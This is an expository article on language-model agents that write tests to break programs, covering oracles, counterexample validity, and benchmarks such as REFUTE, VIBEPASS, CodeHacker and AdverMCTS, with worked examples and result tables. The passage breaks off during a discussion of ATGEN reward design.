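# Agents that write tests to break code

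## Tests, expected results and the attacker's task

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one a correct program should give. Programmers usually write tests for their own code, but researchers now also use language models, which are AI systems that produce text and code, to write them. In one line of this work, the model tries to break a program. It receives a specification, which describes what the program should do, and often the program itself, and it must write a test that the program fails. The model that writes the program is called the coder, and the model that tries to break it is called the attacker or tester. Either may be an agent, meaning a model that can run commands and act on the results over several steps.

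An attacker could instead write a review saying that the function may mishandle repeated values. Somebody would then have to decide whether the review was right, and a fluent description of an imaginary bug looks much like a description of a real one. With a test, a computer can check whether the program returns the expected result. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because running the test doesn't show whether the expected result is correct.

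### What counts as a counterexample

Anyone who submits a program implicitly claims that it returns a correct result on every input the specification allows. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) write this claim as H(x) ⇒ P(x), where H(x) means that the specification allows the input x and P(x) means that the program handles x correctly. A counterexample is an input x* that the specification allows but the program handles incorrectly, so H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false.

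For problems from programming contests, a computer can check both that an input is valid and that the suspect program gets it wrong. Sinha and colleagues run a validator script on the input x*, then run the suspect program A and a known correct program A* on it, and accept the counterexample if A(x*) ≠ A*(x*). The comparison only works where each input has a single right answer. They dropped 152 of their initial 647 problems because several outputs were acceptable or because the program had to interact with a grader.

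It is easy to forget that a test's input must meet the specification. If a specification limits the input to positive integers, a crash on zero is not evidence of a bug. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that in CodeContests, a widely used collection of contest problems, some tests made by altering older tests contain inputs that the problem description rules out.

An attacker that must deliver a complete test has two jobs, then. It has to find an input that trips the program, and it has to work out the right answer on that input. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) scores them separately. The input attack rate is the share of generated inputs that would expose the bug if someone else supplied the correct result. Output accuracy is the share of tests whose expected result is correct, whether or not the program fails on them. The attack rate is the share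 of tests that are valid, with an allowed input and a correct expected result, and also make the buggy program fail. (The paper itself uses "attack rate" for the input alone, so its figures need some care.)

### One bug and three tests

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Code-A1*, a system that trains a coder and a tester against each other. Given a list of integers, the program must find all distinct triples that add up to a target, here zero. The usual program sorts the list, fixes a first number, and puts one marker just after that number and another at the end of the list. If the sum of the three numbers is too low, the lower marker moves up; if it is too high, the upper marker moves down. If the sum is zero, the program records the triple and moves both markers inward. Repeated values would produce repeated triples, so a correct program skips equal neighbours both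 when it picks the first number and when it moves the markers after recording a triple. The coder's program had only the first skip.

For the input [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the right answer is the single triple (-2, 1, 1). The program fixes -2, places its markers on the first and last 1, and records the triple. It then moves both markers inward to the middle 1s, where the sum is zero again, and records the same triple a second time.

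| Test input | Result stated in the test | Buggy program returns | Correct program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | (-2, 1, 1) | (-2, 1, 1), (-2, 1, 1) | (-2, 1, 1) |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| [-1, 0, 1, 2, -1, -4] | (-1, 0, 1) | (-1, -1, 2), (-1, 0, 1) | (-1, -1, 2), (-1, 0, 1) |

The tests on [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and on four zeros are both valid, but only the first exposes the bug. Although the second list contains only duplicates, the markers meet after one hit and the search stops. A fifth zero would have produced a second copy. The program also passed all eight human-written tests for this problem and all eight that the tester wrote before its training.

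The test on [-1, 0, 1, 2, -1, -4] is wrong. Perhaps its author took "distinct triples" to mean triples of distinct numbers, and so left out (-1, -1, 2). A correct program returns both triples and fails the test. The buggy program also gives the right answer on this input and fails, so its failure is no evidence about the missing skip. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that when an assertion (a line of code that checks a result) fails, the fault may lie in the program, the test, the environment or someone's reading of the requirement.

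Even the human-written tests are stricter than the problem. They compare whole lists in order, but the problem text sets no order for the triples. A correct program that returned (-1, 0, 1) before (-1, -1, 2) would fail them.

How an attacker finds a list like [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] depends partly on what it can see. In white-box testing, it reads the program, notices the missing skip, and builds a list with enough equal numbers to need the skip. In black-box testing, it has only the specification, and may well try duplicates as a general precaution but go no further than four zeros. However, an attacker that reads a faulty program can carry the fault over into its expected result.

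### Where the right answer comes from

An oracle is whatever decides whether a program's result is right. In *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) divide a test of a single function into statements that put the code into some state (the prefix) and an assertion about what should then hold (the oracle). For most real programs, the right answers aren't readily available and take a lot of work to find, which testers call the oracle problem. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and sorted them by what someone could cite to defend a disputed verdict. An attacker can use several kinds of oracle, which differ considerably in what they can catch.

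Some failures, such as crashing or running out of memory, are wrong whatever the program is for, so detecting them requires no specification. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, traditionally rely on signs like these. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025), which draws on their work at Meta, points out that checking only for such failures catches a narrow, though egregious, class of bugs. The triple-sum program ends normally and returns a well-formed list, so a fuzzer relying on these signs would miss its bug. A crash also reveals a bug in the program only if the input was allowed. Liang and colleagues observe that the generated test code may have misused the function it was calling.

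A reference solution is a program that people already accept as correct, so it gives the expected result for any allowed input. Contest organisers have one for each problem. Ordinary developers seldom do, since if they already had a correct program they would have little need for the coder's. They can instead have a model write several programs and take the answer on which the programs agree. Mughal and Bilal rank this method below comparing existing programs, and well below using an independently developed reference, because programs from one model are the least independent of each other. For example, if all the programs omit the step that skips duplicates, they will agree on a wrong output that lists the same triple twice.

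An earlier version of the program can play the same role. Its behaviour becomes the standard, and any change counts as a fault. This suits a team that wants to change code without breaking what already works. But tests that must pass on the current version cannot reveal a bug already in it, a limitation Harman and colleagues call the "Regression Only Trap". If the first version of the triple-sum program had lacked the skip, the doubled triple would now be the expected result.

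A tester can check a property of the output without knowing the full correct answer. For triple-sum, a tester could require that every returned triple adds up to zero and that none appears twice. The buggy program fails this test on [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] because it returns a repeated triple. But a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy both requirements. Testers also use properties that relate two runs. For example, shuffling the input should not change the set of triples. The buggy program passes that check because it sorts the list first.

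Finally, the attacker can read the specification, work through the input and predict what a correct program should return. This is the most widely applicable oracle because it needs no second program, but models often get the answer wrong. Mughal and Bilal separate predictions based on a written specification, which a person can inspect, from predictions based only on what the model learned in training, although the assertions can look identical. In just over half of the studies they reviewed, the oracle used no specification.

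### False alarms and missed bugs

Tests can mislead in two ways. A false alarm occurs when a test fails a correct program, as the test that leaves out (-1, -1, 2) would. A missed bug occurs when a buggy program passes every test, as the triple-sum program did with the human-written set. Harman and colleagues use the standard terms, calling a test's wrong failure a false positive and its wrong pass a false negative.

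Papers on contest programming often use these names the other way round. They treat a set of tests as a way to recognise correct programs, so "positive" means accepted. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that extra tests and filtering cut its false positive rate from 62% to 4%, where a false positive is a buggy program that passes. *CodeContests+* (2025) and *Large Language Monkeys* use the terms the same way, and the latter found "false negatives", or correct programs that fail, on 35 of 122 CodeContests problems. But *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025), which also studies contest programs, uses "false negative" for a buggy program that passes. Readers therefore need to check which error a paper is counting before interpreting its figure for "false positives".

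Missed bugs are also the harder error to measure, since counting them would require a list of every bug, including those nobody has found. Harman and colleagues suggest estimating them with mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault, and a test kills it by passing on the original and failing on the copy. Deleting the skips after a hit from a correct triple-sum program produces a mutant much like the coder's program. The test on [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] kills this mutant, but the test on four zeros does not. Killing mutants is a stricter standard than coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, because a test can execute every line without checking the results.

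A long-standing problem with the method is the equivalent mutant, a changed program that behaves exactly like the original. Triple-sum has an example. After finding a triple with the right sum, the reference solution of Wang and colleagues skips equal values at both markers. Removing only the skip at the upper marker never changes the output, so an attacker told to break that mutant has no counterexample to find. The lower marker has already moved to a larger number, so the same upper number now gives too large a sum and the program passes over it anyway.

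### Origins

People were breaking programs with generated inputs long before language models existed. Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented *QuickCheck*, a Haskell tool that is still the model for property-based testing. The programmer states properties that a function should satisfy, and the tool checks them on many random inputs. Generating the inputs takes little effort, and the properties serve as the oracle.

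People also do the attacker's job on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. A contestant whose program has passed a few preliminary tests can lock it, giving up the right to change it. The rules posted by MikeMirzayanov, who created the site, then let that contestant read the programs of rivals in the same room and submit a test to break one of them. According to an earlier post on Codeforces, there are usually between two and ten preliminary tests, and they tend to leave out corner cases, so programs that pass can still have bugs. The system ignores the attempt if the input isn't allowed, and otherwise runs the rival's program on it. A successful "hack" earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50, so an attempt gains points on average when its chance of success is better than one in three. Hort and Moonen collected just over a million attempts, of which about four in ten succeeded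 and 15.4% broke the input rules. A language model that writes complete tests must also state the right answer, which these contestants never have to do because they submit only an input and the site judges the result.

CodeT, published in 2022, uses model-written tests for a different purpose. Liang and colleagues describe it as generating tests to help choose among candidate programs, so a test can be useful even if no one yet knows that a particular program is broken.

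### Reinforcement learning from test results

Test results can also be used to train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score, or reward, is commonly the share of tests that a program passes, so no person has to grade anything. Wang and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward R receives the advantage (R − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Programs that score above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. The coder therefore learns whatever the tests reward. If every test misses the doubled triple, the buggy program receives the full reward and training reinforces it. A wrong test can also lower the reward for a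 correct program. According to Wang and colleagues, even carefully curated benchmarks usually have just three to five tests per problem. The same procedure can train an attacker by rewarding tests that are valid and make programs fail.

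## How an attacker finds an input that breaks a program

With or without such training, an attacker has to search for an input that breaks the program. Most systems combine several search methods.

### Starting from the specification

In black-box testing, an attacker can start by listing the inputs that programs tend to mishandle. For triple-sum, these might be a list with fewer than three numbers, a list with no matching triple, a list whose numbers are all equal and a list of the maximum length.

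Several inputs on such a list may test the same thing. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) accounts for this in its scoring. A model reads a contest problem and writes up to five tests, which are run against a fixed pool of wrong programs. Wrong programs with the same pattern of failures count as one class of bug, and the model gets credit once for each class it exposes, no matter how many of its tests expose it.

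An attacker can also keep track of what it hasn't tested yet. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) compares two ways of doing this with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The model saw either the specification with untested requirements marked or the faulty program with unexecuted lines marked. In one collection of problems, tests written from the marked specification caught 31 faults that the other method missed, while tests written from the marked code caught 4 that the specification method missed. In a second collection, the counts were 28 and 5. The marked code did lead the model to inputs that broke the program, but the resulting tests triggered roughly three times as many faults as they detected, because the model tended to write tests that expected whatever the faulty code already did.

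### Reading the program for a weak assumption

Reading the code is still a good way to find the input. In one Codeforces problem, a program is given a number N and must print four different positive integers that add up to N, at least three of which must be the product of two different primes. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a wrong submission that prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30 whenever N is above 30. The sum is always right, but the program doesn't check that the fourth number differs from the other three. An attacker who notices this can work out that N − 30 equals 6, 10 or 14 when N is 36, 40 or 44. For N = 36, the program prints 6 twice, while a correct program could print 5, 6, 10 and 15.

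An attacker with only the specification might try a very small N and a very large one, and miss all three. A script that tried every N up to 50 would find them without any insight into the code, provided there was a way to check the outputs.

### Writing a program that writes the input

Some bugs show up only on inputs too large for a model to type out. For example, a program that compares every pair of items may give correct answers but run too slowly, which counts as a failure in a contest. Exposing the slowness might take a list of 200,000 numbers in descending order. The model can instead write a few lines of code that print such a list.

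Code can also compute inputs that nobody would guess. Some programs compare strings of text by their hashes, which are numbers calculated from the text, so they treat two different strings as identical if their hashes match. Shi and colleagues calculate that if the hash can take about four billion values, about 75,000 random strings give a 50% chance that two share a hash.

Contest programmers often leave the search to a script, a practice known as stress testing. They write a slow solution, simple enough to trust, to serve as the oracle. The script then runs both the slow solution and the suspect program on thousands of small random inputs and stops when their outputs disagree. Stress testing doesn't help much when only a large input or a rare pattern triggers the bug.

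### REFUTE

Sinha and colleagues built REFUTE, a benchmark that measures how well models find counterexamples. It contains 324 wrong submissions to Codeforces, all of which human experts had broken. The problems cover 34 topics and range from fairly easy to extremely hard.

Sinha and colleagues removed wrong programs that would have made the benchmark too easy. These included programs that a random search could break and programs whose authors seemed to have planted a bug as bait for other contestants. A planted bug can be easy to spot, such as a line that returns a wrong answer for one particular number. Models also couldn't simply look up the answers, because Codeforces doesn't publish the longer breaking tests in full.

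The model receives the problem statement, the input format and the wrong program, and writes code that prints one input. The validator and reference solution then check whether that input is a counterexample, so the model never has to produce the correct output itself.

Even so, the best models broke fewer than 9% of the programs. One of them was o3-mini (high), an OpenAI reasoning model on its highest effort setting, working as an agent that could run code and revise its attempts. Based on its Codeforces rating, it was estimated to be able to solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch, and the gap is too wide to be explained by error in that estimate.

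Running code helped little. When an agent runs an input and the program handles it correctly, the agent learns only that it must try something else. It also has to judge for itself whether the output was right. Also showing the model a correct solution should have removed that second difficulty, but the best score still rose only to 9.3%. Two programs for the same problem can use quite different methods, so comparing their code may not reveal an input on which their outputs differ. An agent could run both on thousands of random inputs, but Sinha and colleagues had already removed the programs that random search could break.

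Sinha and colleagues also noticed that people often generate random inputs with some structure that they expect to cause trouble, while the models seldom tried this. When the researchers told them to, most did worse overall, but the models broke a further 6% of the submissions. Random search evidently worked better as an addition to reasoning about the code than as a replacement for it.

### Newer models

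REFUTE tested the models of early 2025. A year later, *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 newer models a similar task, with 173 wrong programs from 76 contest problems. It told the models that each program had a bug and asked them to write a complete test, including the expected result. The table below shows the percentage of problems that six of these models solved and the percentage of wrong programs they broke.

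| Model | Solves the problem | Writes an allowed input | Input attack rate | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 80.4 | 71.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4 | 89.0 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1 | 88.4 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 89.0 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 89.6 | 31.8 | 26.0 |

Six of the 12 models broke programs more often than they solved problems, and the other six did the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at solving problems but only middling at breaking programs. Models are no longer uniformly worse at breaking code than at writing it, though some still are by a wide margin.

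Newer models might still do poorly on REFUTE. Its bugs came from human contestants, and random search couldn't expose them. The bugs in VIBEPASS came from language models, and every buggy program failed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. Bansal and colleagues also chose problems that at least two of three older models had failed to solve, which probably lowered the solving scores.

The table also shows that many attacks fail because the input is allowed but doesn't expose the bug. Flash-Lite almost always wrote an allowed input, but fewer than a third of its inputs separated the buggy program from a correct one. On average, the models' success rate dropped about 23 percentage points between writing an allowed input and finding one that broke the program. Once they had a breaking input, they usually stated the right answer too. When the models weren't told whether a program had a bug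 and had to decide that first, their average success fell from 61.3% to 49.9%.

### CodeHacker

CodeHacker, which produced the attack on 6, 10 and 14, searches in a more organised way. Shi and colleagues ran it on programs that pass the tests in CodeContests+ but fail the official ones, so each program has a bug that an ordinary set of tests missed. They found about 6,000 of these cases and made them into a benchmark called CodeHackerBench.

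Before attacking any submission, the agent attacks the tools that will judge its tests. It writes illegal inputs that the validator might accept and legal ones that it might reject. If the validator gets any of them wrong, a model is shown the mistake and rewrites the validator, and the process repeats until several rounds in a row find no mistakes. In one problem, the statement allowed values from 0 to 29, but the existing validator rejected any input containing a 0. The agent also attacks the checker, the program that judges outputs when a problem has several acceptable answers, using wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that look unusual. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

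This preparation matters: by the corrected validators, only 71.4% of the tests in the original CodeContests are valid.

The attack then goes as follows:

1. A model acting as analyst reads the submission and looks for a weakness. It can run the submission on small inputs and do calculations in Python. Suppose the program adds up the squares from 1 to N and stores the total as a 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to about 2 billion. The program correctly returns 14 for N = 3. But for N = 1,000,000 a short calculation gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁷, so the total won't fit.
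2. Guided by the analyst's plan, a model writes a C++ program that prints a full-size input. Another generator produces random and extreme inputs, and a third looks for matching hashes if the submission uses them.
3. The validator checks the input, and both the reference solution and the submission run on it. The attack succeeds if the reference solution passes and the submission gives a wrong answer, crashes, or uses too much time or memory.
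4. If the attack fails, the agent sees the result and revises, for up to five rounds.

DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, broke 64.8% of the targets. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 35.7% and Qwen3-32B 23.6%. The models depended heavily on reasoning at length before they answered. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.8% with this reasoning switched off.

The agent's separate parts made less difference. With GPT-5-Mini, removing the revision loop lowered the rate from 51.4% to 46.6%. Removing the analyst lowered it to 49.9%, removing the random and extreme inputs to 50.1%, and removing the hash attack to 51.0%. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used the kind of hash that the hash attack targets, but it broke all of those. As in REFUTE, seeing the results of failed attempts helped somewhat, but success depended mostly on having a good initial idea about the bug. DeepSeek's successful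 attacks by direct generation needed only 1.24 rounds of refinement on average.

The 64.8% and 9% rates aren't comparable. The 64.8% comes from newer models, and Shi and colleagues didn't remove programs that random search could break. CodeHacker also uses a reference solution to confirm each success, and an attacker on a new program wouldn't have one.

#### What the new tests did to benchmark verdicts

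Shi and colleagues added the successful attacks to CodeContests+ and ran the collection's programs again. The tests now rejected 96.3% of the wrong programs on problems with a single right answer, up from 85.7%, and 96.1% on problems with several acceptable answers, up from 84.0%. The agent had written the added tests against wrong programs from the same collection, though, so the gain would probably be smaller on programs it had never seen.

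The share of supposedly correct programs that passed also fell by about 0.2 percentage points on both kinds of problem. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that some accepted programs had hidden bugs. Invalid tests could cause the same drop, but experts inspected a random sample of 600 attacks and found them all valid.

On problems with several acceptable answers, the existing tests rejected 82.1% of wrong programs after the corrected validators removed invalid inputs, down from 82.2%. A few wrong programs had been failing only on those inputs.

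Verdicts on new programs written by language models changed less. Under the stricter tests, the share of solutions judged correct fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. This moved GPT-5-Mini from 0.2 points behind Gemini 3.0 Flash to 0.2 points ahead.

### AdverMCTS

CodeHacker starts with a program known to be wrong and a solution known to be right. A coder working on a new problem has neither, so *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) produces many candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If two programs give different answers to a problem with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

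Two agents, a solver and an attacker, take turns, and each uses Monte Carlo tree search. This method grows a tree of partial ideas, tries some of them out, and goes back to the branches that have done well. To avoid settling too early, it also favours branches it has seldom visited. At each fork it picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the branch's estimated value so far, P is the probability that the language model gives to that branch, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets how much exploring to do. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the branch has to rely on its results.

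Each branch in the solver's tree is a step of reasoning about the problem. After each new step, the model writes a complete program. The program joins a pool of candidates if it passes the public tests (at most five per problem) and every test the attacker has contributed so far.

Each branch of the attacker's tree is a testing idea, such as checking what happens when N is 0. For each idea, the model reads the programs in the pool and writes several inputs. The system runs the whole pool on each input and keeps the input with the highest reward. The reward is zero if all the programs give the same output. Suppose the pool holds two triple-sum programs and only one skips repeated values properly. The list of four zeros gets no reward because both programs return the same triple. The programs return different outputs for [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], so that list gets a reward.

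Disagreement shows that some program is wrong but not which one. A language model therefore reads the problem, the input and the competing outputs, and either picks the correct output or discards the test. If it picks one, the input and that output become a permanent test. The system lowers the value of the branches of reasoning that led to the failing programs, and later programs must also pass the new test. At the end, the system chooses the program that passes the most public tests and breaks ties with the attacker's tests.

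AdverMCTS, using the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct in all the roles, solved 49.7% of 300 problems from APPS and 38.0% of 300 from TACO, two collections of contest problems. The strongest rival methods solved 43.7% and 35.0%. Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts replaced or removed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each case, and its last row is a similar tree search with no attacker.

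| Version | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.7 | 38.0 |
| Attacker can't see the candidate programs | 46.0 | 34.7 |
| Attacker samples ideas separately, with no tree | 45.7 | 34.0 |
| Attacker picks branches at random | 43.7 | 32.3 |
| Majority vote replaces the arbiter | 43.7 | 32.7 |
| No attacker | 43.4 | 31.0 |

The attacker helped little when a majority vote replaced the arbiter, because the vote often assigned the wrong expected output to the attacker's inputs. On TACO, only 37.9% of the tests labelled by vote were valid, compared with 79.9% with the arbiter, because most of the candidates often shared the same wrong answer.

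Letting the attacker search longer didn't always help either. On the hardest APPS problems, going from one round of attack to two raised the share solved from 31% to 36%, but further rounds helped little and sometimes hurt. Li and colleagues think a longer search finds inputs on which the programs disagree only because the inputs are barely valid or ambiguous. However long it searches, the attacker earns no reward for an input on which every candidate program makes the same mistake.

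Li and colleagues measured the most that better tests could help by giving the version without an attacker the full hidden test suite to search with. That version solved 55.3% of the APPS problems and 43.7% of the TACO problems. By that measure, the attacker provided about half the benefit of complete tests.

### What a failed attack shows

If an attacker fails to break a program, the program may be correct, or the attacker may have missed the bug. To weigh these possibilities, one needs to know how often the attacker breaks programs that really are wrong. Call this share r, and let f be the share of correct programs that it wrongly rejects. When a program survives, the odds that it has a bug become

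new odds = old odds × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Suppose a program is as likely to be wrong as right, and a reference solution rules out false alarms (f = 0). If an attacker that breaks 9% of wrong programs, about the best rate on REFUTE, fails to break this one, the chance that it has a bug falls from 50% to 48%. If an attacker that breaks 65% of wrong programs fails, the chance falls to 26%.

Li and colleagues' attacker caught 165 (56.7%) of the 291 wrong programs that had passed the public tests, but it also rejected 16.1% of the correct ones. Their figures imply that about 52% of the programs were wrong before the attack, and that about 35% of those it did not reject were still wrong.

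The value of r has to be estimated from programs like the one in question. Claude Opus 4.6 broke about 80% of the wrong programs in VIBEPASS, but we can infer little from this about how it would do on bugs like those in REFUTE. A team can estimate r for its own code by planting bugs, called mutants, which Meta already uses to guide test writing. The estimate assumes that real bugs are about as hard to find as planted ones. Test coverage is not a substitute for this estimate. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examines test suites built to standard coverage criteria for code written by language models. Even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the right behaviour, the corrected suites detected at most about 30% of the faults.

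Running a weak attacker many times may not make up for its weakness, because attackers tend to miss the same bugs. If each of three attackers caught half of all bugs, and their misses were unrelated, only one bug in eight would escape all three. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tests whether models can find inputs that crash real open-source programs, each with at least one confirmed vulnerability. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found a bug in 60 of 77 cases, but no model in the study found one in 13 of the cases.

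In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap among agents that report bugs without having to write tests. The agents searched 20 code repositories for the 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent found 20.8% of them. Most of the other reports described real bugs that were not among the 2,457. Within a given type of bug, separate runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. A second run of the same agent therefore adds less assurance than its success rate alone suggests.

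Trying a different search method can help more than repeating the same one. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) tested human-maintained and AI-written versions of ten utility programs with two fuzzers. One fed the programs random inputs, and the other, AFL++, used feedback about which parts of the code each input reached. Together they found 17 crashes and 7 hangs. AFL++ found more of the hangs and ten of the crashes, but it missed the other seven crashes, which only the random fuzzer found.

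## Why generated tests are often wrong

An attacker that looks for wrong answers has to know the right ones, and many of its tests fail on this point.

### Seven kinds of error

Each row of this table gives a small example of one way a test can go wrong.

| Error | What the specification asks for | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden input | Divide one number by another | Divides the letter "a" by the letter "b" |
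| Wrong expected result | Say whether a year is a leap year | Expects "yes" for 1900 |
| Requirement missing from the specification | Return a list's numbers in ascending order | Also checks that the original list hasn't changed |
| One answer required where several are correct | Return any two positive integers that add up to 10 | Accepts only 3 and 7 |
| Ambiguous specification | Round to the nearest whole number | Expects 3 for 2.5 |
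| Broken scaffolding | Anything | Calls a helper function that doesn't exist |
| Flaky behaviour | Put three different items in random order | Checks that the order has changed |

The leap-year example comes from Mughal and Bilal. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 1900 wasn't a leap year, but a model that checks only for divisibility by 4 will give "yes" as the expected answer.

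Some of these errors are easy to catch. A test with broken scaffolding (the code that sets up the test and calls the program) usually won't compile or stops early. A validator can reject forbidden inputs. Repeated runs usually expose flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. A random order of three items matches the original order one time in six, so the shuffling test has about an 84% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Tests with the other four errors compile, run and give the same result every time, as good tests do.

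An ambiguous task may have no single right answer. Many people learn at school to round 2.5 up to 3, but Python's built-in function rounds it to 2. A reference solution will return one of these, so a test that expects the other will look wrong.

Even so, ambiguity may not explain many of the errors. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and described the correct behaviour in plain language. Five models wrote code to produce the expected results without seeing the library's code. The best, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' reading on 89% of test cases on average, and the worst, Mistral-7B, on 66%. ChatGPT 5.1 rated the descriptions for ambiguity. All five models handled one of the two most ambiguous descriptions perfectly but struggled with the clearest one, which concerned spaces in text. A clear description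 evidently doesn't guarantee a correct test, though ten bugs are too few to establish how much ambiguity matters.

### How often the expected result is wrong

In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write complete tests from the descriptions in seven collections of programming problems, then examined the incorrect tests by hand. In six of the collections, between 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected result, and the rest had a bad input. In the seventh, they attributed none of the errors to the input.

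Those figures are shares of the incorrect tests, so we can't tell from them how many tests were incorrect. To measure that, Huang and colleagues fixed 20 inputs for each problem and asked models only for the expected results. GPT-4.1-mini, a somewhat larger model, was right about 80% of the time on HumanEval, a set of short, mostly easy functions. It was right 46% of the time on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and 20% on ULT, a set of complex Python functions.

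The errors also tended to fall on the same problems. If each HumanEval answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, the model would get all 20 answers for a problem right about 1% of the time, but it did so 27% of the time. Writing more tests therefore won't help much when the model has misunderstood the problem.

Newer models make different mistakes. Section 2 described VIBEPASS, in which 12 models from early 2026 tried to break programs they had been told were faulty. The table splits their incorrect tests into those with a forbidden input and those with an allowed input but a wrong expected result, both as percentages of all tests.

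| Model | Forbidden input | Wrong expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.4 | 20.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 13.6 | 8.3 |

Only GPT-5 nano and Flash-Lite, both small models, got the expected result wrong more often than the input. So on contest problems, the expected result is still the main source of errors for weak models, but no longer for strong ones.

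The forbidden-input figures may be somewhat too high. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write the validators and checked that they accepted the official test inputs. A validator could pass that check and still reject unusual but valid inputs, which attackers tend to try. CodeHacker found one such validator, which rejected any input containing a 0.

#### Tests for real projects

Tests generated for real code can also be unusable. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) prompted four models in four ways to write tests for 895 complex Java functions. Of the 14,320 resulting test files, 3,991 (about 28%) were unusable.

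| Problem | Test files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 1,437 | 10.0% |
| Placeholder with no real test | 1,073 | 7.5% |
| Stops with an unexpected error | 707 | 4.9% |
| Wrong expected result | 623 | 4.4% |
| Runs too long, or other failure | 54 | 0.4% |
| Unclassified | 97 | 0.7% |

Scaffolding caused far more problems here than incorrect expected results did. Many files didn't compile because they used a private part of the code or a name that the compiler couldn't find. The placeholders all came from one test-writing tool and check only that "true" is true, so they would pass on any program. GPT-5.4 produced unusable files 13.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open-weight model. Having the model plan its tests before writing them cut the overall rate of unusable files from 32.7% to 21.5%.

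The 4.4% needs careful interpretation because the models could read each function, and Shi, Luo and colleagues used that same function as the reference. They counted an expected result as wrong only if it disagreed with what the code did, so a test that repeated a bug in the function counted as right.

Older models did worse on whole projects. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 to generate tests for every class in six Java projects. On average, nearly 20% of the tests didn't compile and almost 43% didn't pass. The tests were again judged against the existing code, so some of the failing ones may have correctly described what the code should do.

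Contest problems and real projects give such different rates for several reasons. A contest problem states the limits on its input, and a test is just text in and text out, so there is little setup code to get wrong. The hard part is the algorithm, and a model may have to work through many steps to find the right answer. In a real project, the answer may be easier to find, especially when the model can read the code, but the test has to build the right objects and call them properly. Real projects also rarely have a full specification, so researchers use the current code instead.

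The studies also count different things. Huang and colleagues counted single expected results, while Shi, Luo and colleagues counted whole files, which fail if even one assertion is wrong. Comparing the 4.4% with the figures from *Nexus* therefore doesn't show that models are better at testing real software.

### Why good attacks are error-prone

The inputs that break programs are often corner cases, whose correct outputs are hard to work out. For example, the year 1900 breaks a leap-year program that leaves out the rule about centuries. But a tester that also overlooks the rule will expect 1900 to be a leap year, so the buggy program will pass. The tester would easily get 2023 and 2024 right, but those years rarely expose bugs.

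Some answers are hard to work out because they take a lot of arithmetic. Section 2 described a program that adds up squares and stores the total in a variable too small to hold it. A tester can easily see that N = 1,000,000 will break the program, but stating the exact total is hard without running code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *ATGEN*, using reinforcement learning to train small models to write tests. In one experiment, they varied only the reward. One version of the tester was rewarded separately for a correct expected result and for an input that would break the program. Another was rewarded only when the whole test was correct and broke the program. A third received a mixture of all the rewards.

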